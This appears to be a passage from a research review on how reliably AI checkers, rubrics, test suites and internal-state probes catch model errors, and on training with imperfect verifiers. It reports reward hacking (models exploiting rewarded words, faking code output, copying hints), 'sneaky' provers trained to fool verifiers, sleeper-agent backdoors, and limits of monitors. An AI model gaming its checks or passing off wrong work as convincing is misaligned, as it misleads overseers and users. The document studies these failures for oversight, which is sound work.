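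Choosing a checker from a different company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared models from the same family and from different families, using probes (simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity) rather than the models' text answers. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

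Mixing families had little effect because a lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, while a less accurate partner enlarges the first. Two of the five families contained a single model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, mixing families reduced shared errors by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models having different makers.

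Mixing model families might help more when both models are accurate, because most of their shared errors then come from correlation. If each model accepts 5% of false claims, for example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share that both accept from 2.0% to 1.5%, leaving about three quarters of the shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. Suppose that two weak models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2, and two strong models each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. Both weak models accept the same false claim 7.2% of the time, and both strong models do so 3.1% of the time, so users are safer with the strong pair. But when the first strong model accepts a false claim, the second also accepts it 62%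 of the time, compared with 36% for the weak pair, so the second model is less useful as a check even though both models are more accurate.

Adding more judges has the same limitation. In a 2026 analysis cited by Gorbett and colleagues, Kohli found that a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much independent information as two votes.

Some shared errors can be detected without ground truth. Gorbett and colleagues extend Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks to pairs of models by asking both models about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check cannot detect a shared error when both models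 accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are also consistent.

These models gave one-word verdicts on fixed claims without reasoning first, so the rates may be quite different for long proofs. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another wrote.

### The cognitive well

In all of these tests, the checker judged finished work. When a solver instead keeps revising its proof to meet the checker's objections, both models can end up accepting a wrong proof, because the revisions fix only the flaws that the models can detect. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well".

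It is unclear how common this is. Luong and colleagues, whose test produced the earlier figure of 28 problems out of 30, most of them with wrong proofs, allowed up to 100 runs per problem. Dang and colleagues ran the same system once. It accepted a proof for 15 of the problems, and an automatic grader with a reference solution gave full marks to 14 of the 15. The extra runs may explain much of the difference. The system stops once it accepts a proof, so the problems it can't solve get the most attempts, and each attempt is another chance for a wrong proof to pass.

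The one wrong proof that Dang and colleagues found contained a statement that it was incomplete and two partial results described as rigorously proven. The checker accepted it in six of 20 further gradings. When they deleted the statement, the checker never accepted the proof. Apparently the statement led the checker to judge whether the partial results were true rather than whether they solved the problem. The system required five acceptances in a row, which at a 30% chance each time would happen about once in 400 tries if the gradings were independent. A system that can submit hundreds of such proofs could well get one accepted.

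To address this, Dang and colleagues take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model. One copy tries to prove the claim and another tries to prove its opposite. If the opposite turns out to be true, the solver has a reason to abandon the whole approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their system scored 55% on the 30 problems with this stage and 34% without it, even when they gave the version without it ample computation.

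Dang and colleagues suggest that the stage works partly because a plausible but wrong proof biases the model's judgement of the claims inside it. Their direct test of that explanation is not very convincing. The model settled 30 of 73 claims when it saw each claim alone, and 25 when it also saw the original problem and earlier attempts to solve it. They emphasise that the model failed to settle 20 of the 30 when it saw the extra text. But given the totals, it must have settled 15 other claims only with that text, and a split of 20 to 15 could easily be due to chance.

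A checker in such a loop should also be stricter than an ordinary grader, because rejecting a good solution usually just leads to another round of revision, while accepting a wrong one can end the search. On 1,000 solutions that people had graded, Dang and colleagues' checker accepted 17% of the poor ones and rejected 26% of the good ones. A version that could also read three earlier attempts at the problem agreed better with the human grades but accepted 27% of the poor solutions, and the system seemed to work worse with it.

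### Checking medical advice and research proposals

Developers who want a model to grade medical advice often give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the question. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer becomes wrong. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from three benchmarks (HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench) and had another model insert a single error into each answer without using the rubric. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, invented studies and failures to send a patient for urgent care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

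On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers. In one example, an answer altered to give a dose 100 times too high got the same score as the original. Farrow and colleagues counted each pair as 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered answer scored higher. An average of 0.5 would mean that the scores carried no information about which answer was altered. The average on HealthBench was 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower.

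The figure for HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians outscored physicians on this benchmark, but given that figure, the result is little evidence of how often its answers contain errors like these. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has about 11, which probably explains part of the difference between their figures.

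Rubrics worked best when a criterion specified the altered fact. Rubric writers can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention urgent care, but they can't list every number that might be wrong. Wrong doses and treatment thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these errors could change a patient's care. If no criterion covers the dose, a grader has nowhere to record a wrong one, even if it detects the mistake. Two other grading models gave similar results on HealthBench, so a better grader may not help much.

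Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion to the rubric for each of their 13 types of error. This caught 91% of invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The second was to split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each. They tested this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, each made up of an original answer and a copy with an error inserted. It flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. Still, a doctor who had to investigate every flag might soon stop reading them.

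Judging research proposals is harder still, because there may be no single fact for a checker to look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. If each pair counts as one observation, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

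Newer models did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below 50% on 92 pairs of proposals and that two other recent models scored near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's score could be bad luck, so it doesn't show that the model systematically prefers worse proposals. But its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had found nearly all the serious errors in the K2 Team's mathematics papers, so being good at checking proofs does not seem to make a model good at judging research plans.

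## Training experiments with imperfect checkers

Kong and colleagues' proof checker kept missing some flaws however many times they ran it. A developer who used a checker like that to train a model would keep rewarding proofs with those flaws. Experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much harm this does. In one, code models trained on weak tests learned about as much as models trained on strict ones. In another, the share of answers that a checker accepted rose to 99% while the share that were correct fell to 2%.

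Both experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces RLHF's reward model with a check of each answer, such as running a program on tests or comparing a result with a known solution. The model usually writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

### Random noise and repeatable gaps

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and, each time it checks a wrong answer, has a 20% chance of accepting it. Over many attempts, the reward for any wrong answer averages 0.2, while the reward for a right answer is 1. Individual rewards are often misleading, but the model still learns to give right answers, only more slowly.

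Now suppose that one wrong answer in five always passes and the rest never do. The wrong answers that pass earn an average reward of 1, the same as right answers, however long training continues. A model that learns to give only those answers gets full reward without solving any problems. The checker's false acceptance rate then rises from 20% to 100%, although the checker hasn't changed.

If a checker's errors are random, a right answer earns on average 1 − *a* − *f* more reward than a wrong one, where *a* is the false acceptance rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Training should still favour right answers as long as this difference is above zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct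 rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so some models tolerate much less noise than others.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeatable errors directly. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and added one kind of error at a time to an accurate checker. With the accurate checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement.

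Repeatable errors did more damage. In some runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word:

- When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Once every answer passed, there was no difference in reward left to learn from. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the accurate checker.
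- When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and to make up the output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended mostly on how often the untrained model already used the phrase and whether its answers with that phrase tended to be right. Rewarding a common phrase caused a collapse if the phrase appeared with wrong answers, and usually stopped progress early if it appeared with right ones. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers faded before the model could exploit them.

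The false acceptance rate before training did not predict these results well. In another test, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers halved the accepted range to cover only one side of the correct answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

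Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected everything written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic.

### Code models trained on leaky tests

Egashira and colleagues chose their checker's errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in tests that developers already use. MBPP is a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and Liu and colleagues later generated about 105 more tests per problem. In July 2026, Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same 250 problems and the same amount of computation. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang registered the main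 analyses before collecting the data, and so could not choose them to suit the results.

Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by having the untrained model write 16 solutions to each problem and running both sets of tests on them. A problem's leakiness was the share of solutions passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. For example, if ten solutions passed the original tests and four of those failed the extra ones, the leakiness was 40%.

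This audit predicted well where training would reward errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems. On the 77 problems it flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

But the model did not learn to produce more of these errors. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group trained on the original tests collected 8.4 points more reward than the other group. It scored only 0.2 points lower on 292 new problems graded with extra tests (90% interval: 0.7 lower to 0.4 higher).

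That is somewhat reassuring, but training raised scores on the new problems by only about two points in either group, so a loss of 0.7 points would be about a third of the gain.

Several findings help explain why the errors did not spread. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. Right and wrong programs that passed in the same group of attempts got the same reward, so training specifically favoured errors only when every passing program in a group was wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups with any passing program. The errors also had little in common. All 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest recurring source of errors were different.

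Two other small models gave similar results, and their errors still didn't increase in new runs of 800 steps. However, the test for one of them would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests confirmed that 48% were wrong (95% interval: 36% to 60%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The estimate of wrong programs was 69% under Zhang's first set of rules, and it fell as the audit uncovered more problems with the stricter tests. So about 7% of all rewarded programs were wrong, half the share that failed the stricter tests.

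### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when training on an imperfect checker makes a model worse. They assumed the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share *p* of all answers, and a share *q* of the accepted answers are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*).

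Training pushes *p* up. Correctness falls when

*p* × (growth of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth of *p*).

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of answers and 30% of those are wrong. If acceptance rises by one point, that adds about 0.7 points to the share of correct answers, but if the error rate among accepted answers also rises by two points, that subtracts about 1.6. The reward goes up even though the model gives fewer correct answers.

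Whether *q* grows depends on how the answers are related inside the model. Let *c*, *w* and *n* be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers more likely. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, the wrong share grows when

(*w* − *c*)·(*c* − *n*) + *q*|*w* − *c*|² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours wrongly accepted answers even more. It can also be negative, which holds the errors back. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because errors that are already common have more influence on training. In the simplest case, a model chooses between one correct answer, one wrong answer that passes and one answer that fails. The wrong answer then gains relative to the correct one whenever it is already more common.

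In simulations with simple models, the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start strongly affected how correctness changed during training. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. These thresholds don't apply generally, since changing only the rejected answers could also determine whether correctness fell.

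They then tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the checker tested only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that fail the check. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the share of answers to test prompts that the checker accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

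### What the training record cannot show

A developer who saw only the reward in that experiment would have thought training was going very well. Moya and colleagues prove that even a record of every prompt, answer, reward and parameter update would not have helped.

Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so the same verdicts produce the same training record whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise the alarm in both cases or in neither. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones, and no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers.

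The proof has the same structure as Mahran's theorem about evaluators that cannot tell two outputs apart, and it does not account for what a monitor knows about the task itself. Someone who reads a program and knows what it should do has extra information, and a stronger set of tests also provides some.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Training could simply move against *w*, the direction that makes the known errors more likely. But correct and wrong answers depend on the same parameters, so this might make correct answers rarer too. To avoid that, they first remove the part of *w* that lies along *r*, the direction that increases acceptance, and move against what remains:

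*w* − (*r*·*w* / |*r*|²)*r*.

For small steps, this does not change how fast acceptance grows, so any fall in wrongly accepted answers must come with an equal rise in correctly accepted ones. The guarantee depends on the audits covering every error the model might produce and on the correction being stronger than the pressure from the reward.

It worked well on the digit task. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, which took about 72 audits per run. Moving directly against *w* did as well by the end (98.4% and 96.1%), though it improved more slowly with full auditing. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the audits rather than the geometry.

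Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty checker with an accurate one on some training steps. Doing so on one step in ten largely fixed the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed unless they did it on every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the rewarded word but also learned to solve the problems.

In both experiments, the auditor was a program with access to the right answers. A person auditing a narrowly superhuman system would miss some errors, and training would keep rewarding those errors.

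### Why both results can hold

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how common it is than on whether the model can find it and reproduce it. The code and digit experiments fit this well:

| | Zhang | Moya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of accepted answers before or early in training | about 15% by the stricter tests, about 7% after inspection | 56% |
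| Wrong share at the end | about the same | 98% |
| How to pass without being correct | a different mistake on each problem | copy the hint, on every problem |
| Effect on correct answers | slight rise | fall from 30.5% to 2.2% |

In the code experiment, the wrong share hardly grew, so by Moya and colleagues' condition, correctness should have risen along with acceptance, and it did. The skills that help a model write correct code are useful on every problem, while a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help with the next. In the digit experiment, copying the hint always worked, and the model had already learned to do it.

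Neither experiment closely resembles training a narrowly superhuman system. Zhang's models were small and improved little, and Moya and colleagues set up a shortcut and taught it to the model in advance. But models can discover shortcuts that nobody showed them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an AI judge tended to accept answers that began with words that normally introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

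Subtle errors could follow either pattern. A wrong sign in a proof is specific to that proof, so rewarding it probably teaches the model little. But making up statistics to support an answer, as one of Wen and colleagues' models did, could work on almost any question that a hurried reader has to judge.

### Watching the gap during training

Together, these studies support a procedure for finding rewarded errors, although none of them tested all of it:

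1. Before training, sample answers from the model, run both the planned checker and a stronger one, and inspect the answers on which they disagree.
2. Repair the worst gaps, and keep the stronger check out of the reward.
3. Throughout training, apply the stronger check to a random sample of the answers that earned a reward.
4. Compare the two scores over time, and investigate if the gap grows.

The initial audit can save a lot of work because the gaps tend to be concentrated in a few problems. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the rewarded errors. However, 16 samples per problem are too few to find every gap. Programs written during training exposed weak tests on 74 problems where the audit had found none.

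How the gap changes during training also matters. In the digit experiment, acceptance exceeded correctness by 39 points at the start and 97 at the end. In the code experiment, the gap stayed about the same size throughout. A steady gap means the reward overstates the model's ability, while a growing one suggests the model is learning to exploit the checker. The early steps need particular attention. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted approximate answers, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.

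Small samples can miss a slow change. If errors doubled from 5% to 10% of rewarded answers, two samples of 200 would barely be enough to detect it. Checking that many answers may be practical when the stronger check is a set of tests, but 200 expert reviews of long proofs at every stage of training would be very expensive.

The stronger check stays outside the reward because a model trained on it could learn to exploit its gaps too. Corrections like the one by Moya and colleagues conflict with this because they use audit results in training. A developer could do both by using some audits for correction and saving others for measurement. Even then, the saved audits would reveal only errors the auditor can recognise.

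The procedure's main weakness for narrowly superhuman systems is that the gap can shrink while the model gets worse, if errors shift towards ones that the stronger check also misses. Zhang has some evidence that this stronger check is harder to find for better models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading programs without running them, scored about 0.9 at separating the small models' rewarded errors from correct programs, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.62 on programs it had written itself. When it and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged each other's programs, they still scored only about 0.6, so the errors may have been hard to see whoever the judge was. These results cover only two models and one set of problems.

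Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a trustworthy score alongside the training reward, and measure the checker's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Prover-verifier games

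A developer can also train the model to give answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In its helpful role, the prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in its sneaky role, it tries to do so with wrong ones.

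Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first round, these all come from the untrained prover.
2. They train the prover against that verifier. A prompt tells it which role to play, and it earns the most for a convincing solution that suits its role.
3. They add solutions from both roles to the mixture for the next verifier, and start again with fresh copies of the prover and verifier.

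The sneaky role works much as the programmers who inserted bugs to train CriticGPT did, but automatically. It looks for mistakes that the current verifier misses, which gives the next verifier examples of them. The helpful role has to write its solutions in a way that distinguishes them from the sneaky ones.

The sneaky solutions became harder to spot. Early ones were full of obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. A later one was for a problem in which two people split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution is clearly laid out but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of gallons they need to buy from three to four, and each person's share from $75 to $100.

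In the main runs, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computation used to train the prover. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 80%, compared with about 60% for the helpful prover. Researchers call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

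To find out whether the solutions were also clearer to people, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge them, allowing 45 seconds for each solution. They dropped four people whose verdicts were no better than chance and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. As the correctness-only prover trained, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and many more of them were correct.

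Making answers clear to a small model seems to have also made them clearer to people in a hurry, at least on simple arithmetic problems. This is encouraging because the game used no human feedback.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker, coming from a pilot in which ten people became less accurate at judging them in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the decline is real, training a prover to fool a small verifier also makes it better at fooling people. A developer would then have good reason to keep the sneaky prover away from users, which is harder when the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles.

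The verifier's size also affects the game. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable, and the prover wrote rambling, repetitive solutions that were often wrong. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not get harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot judge the solutions at all, and that the sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have helped in both cases.

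If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, even a verifier of a suitable size can learn to tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics. At the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role, but by the last round it did little better than guessing. With a different reward, the styles stayed distinct, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

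In every version of the game, researchers need problems with known answers to train either model. For a narrowly superhuman system, they would have to train on problems people can already settle and hope the clearer style carries over to ones people can't. Kirchner and colleagues used only one type of problem, so they did not test whether the style carries over.

### Separating solving from explaining

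Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution in a form a verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one. Kim and Lee train the verifier on both kinds of output, as in the original game.

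They used Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier:

| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Original game, with one prover for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the original game probably exaggerates the advantage, because the single prover had to write its checkable solution without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

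They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over two rounds, which could make errors easier to find or just make the text look tidier.

The solver is wrong on about 43% of the problems, and the translator is supposed to keep those answers too, ideally with an explanation that exposes the mistake. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses more reward the more convincing its explanation is, but only among explanations that the verifier scores above average. Any explanation below average gets a flat penalty of 2, which is more than an above-average one can lose in the groups of four that Kim and Lee used. The translator therefore still has an incentive to make wrong answers look fairly convincing. Only a test with human readers could show whether people would accept more of those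 wrong answers from the translator than from the solver alone.

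## Evidence from models' internal states and self-reports

A narrowly superhuman system may have no stronger checker to audit its answers. But the system might contain evidence that an answer is wrong, since it has more relevant knowledge than its overseers. Researchers have tried to read that evidence from models' internal activity and to train models to report their own faults. Both approaches can work only if the model contains some sign of the error.

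### Known, uncertain and unrecognised errors

Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. It may represent Canberra as the capital but output Sydney because the user seemed to expect that answer. It may assign substantial probability to each of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. Or it may have learned the wrong answer, so that its internal activity looks much the same as when it gives Paris as the capital of France.

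| Kind of error | State of the model | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It represents its answer as false | Reading its internal activity, or training it to report honestly |
| Uncertain | It gives weight to several answers | The same methods, or asking repeatedly and comparing the answers |
| Unrecognised | Nothing distinguishes the answer from a correct one | Ground truth, a formal proof, or a checker that knows better |

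Mahran's theorem implies that methods based on a model's internal states fail on errors the model does not recognise, because they cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a right one that produces the same internal activity. Honesty doesn't help either, because a perfectly honest model would still report its wrong answer as correct.

The boundary depends partly on the method. A model might be wrongly sure of many drug doses, and a classifier trained on enough checked answers could learn to flag questions about doses. It would have learned where the model tends to go wrong, without finding any sign of error in the particular answer. People would also need to know the right doses to train the classifier.

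A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated errors where a model lacks the answer from errors it makes despite having it. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of errors of the second kind came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

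*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts errors by whether they persist when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Some disappear, so a consistency check can expose them, while others recur whatever the wording.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. At a chosen point in the model, such as one layer at the last word of an answer, that activity is a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The usual probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong:

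*P*(wrong) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on examples with known labels. The model itself does not change.

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. A respectable AUROC can hide many unrecognised errors. If a share *u* of the wrong answers look just like right ones, and the probe ranks all the other wrong answers above every right one, its AUROC is

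(1 − *u*) × 1 + *u* × 0.5 = 1 − *u*/2.

So a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 might have no information at all about 40% of the errors.

### Implanted flaws and ordinary mistakes

Wen and colleagues tested a probe on two kinds of faulty program. The first came from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Earlier work had shown that a probe could detect these programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. The second came from the model in Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment, whose errors had misled human reviewers. The probe did little better than chance on these programs, and so did a small neural network used in its place, even though they reported the best result from many settings.

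The original probe was trained on an example unrelated to code, a question asking whether the model was a helpful AI, paired with the answers yes and no. Anthropic, which developed the method, explains that it works because sleeper agents represent very prominently whether a prompt will make them misbehave. The probe therefore detects a switch between two modes of behaviour, one of which happens to produce flawed code. RLHF installs no such switch, and a model may write wrong programs in much the same way as it writes correct ones.

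The RLHF model may still have had some internal sign of its errors. The probe was trained on questions about helpfulness, so it may have missed that sign, and a probe trained on the model's own right and wrong programs might have done better. Chandna and colleagues, who found the faults in the training set-up, did not retest the probe. Still, the contrast shows that a detector's near-perfect score on implanted flaws is very weak evidence that it will detect ordinary ones.

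*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, August 2026) reports a similar contrast within a single task. The researchers gave five small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. Probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. But the models sometimes recovered from the error, and the same probes were close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. This is partly because the researchers trained the probes only to tell altered problems from unaltered ones, so the probes may have given every altered problem a high score.

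### Probes trained on ordinary mistakes

Probes do better on natural errors when researchers train them on natural errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 200 others. Its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe indicated an error. On four other models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems.

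Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. Their probe may instead mostly detect hard problems. To check this, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts got higher error scores, but if the scores are normally distributed, the reported gaps correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.54 to 0.69, depending on the model.

The probe's weak performance at choosing between solutions also suggests that it recognises hard problems rather than wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and at least one was right for 88% of the problems. Picking the solution with the lowest error score gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. Such a probe can still help an overseer decide which answers to send to an expert, but it won't show which of two competing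 answers to believe.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, come closest to testing which kinds of error a probe misses. They had two Qwen3 models solve hard mathematics problems with long written reasoning. They then restarted each failed attempt from many points along the way, 8 or 16 times per point, to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. This sorted the failures into three groups:

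- In a near miss, the right answer remained within reach to the end, so another attempt might well have succeeded.
- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start.
- In the remaining failures, the model had a chance until one particular step, after which it almost never recovered.

The probe counted as missing an error when it gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. With the larger model, which has eight billion parameters, it missed 47% of the near misses, 81% of the failures caused by a single fatal step, and about 81% of the capability gaps. Near misses resemble uncertain errors, since the model produces different answers on different attempts. The errors that the model would keep making were much harder for the probe to detect, as one would expect if many of them were unrecognised.

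But Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same internal activity, using the success rates of the restarted attempts as well as the final verdicts. This probe tended to rate failures with a fatal step as worse than near misses, reversing the first probe's order. So when a probe misses an error, the internal activity may still contain a sign of it that a differently trained probe would detect.

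The first probe's overall AUROC was 0.81. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared, scored 0.77. Analysing the text alone could therefore reveal much of what the probe detected.

### Signals that predict self-correction

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether a model's internal activity predicts what happens when it checks its own work. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, getting 75.5% right, and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let the model answer again. They trained probes on the model's activity at the line break just after the original answer, before any instruction to check it.

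The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the best combination of outward signals, which included the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to the words in its answer.

| What the signal predicts | Internal activity | Best outward signals |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will call its answer wrong | 0.986 | 0.908 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.715 |
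| Whether replacing a wrong answer will give a right one | 0.614 | 0.475 |

The model's internal signal was more informative than anything the model stated. In the last row, the outward signals were useless, and the probe scored 0.614, a modest improvement over 0.524 for stated confidence alone. The result was stronger for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774 against 0.568).

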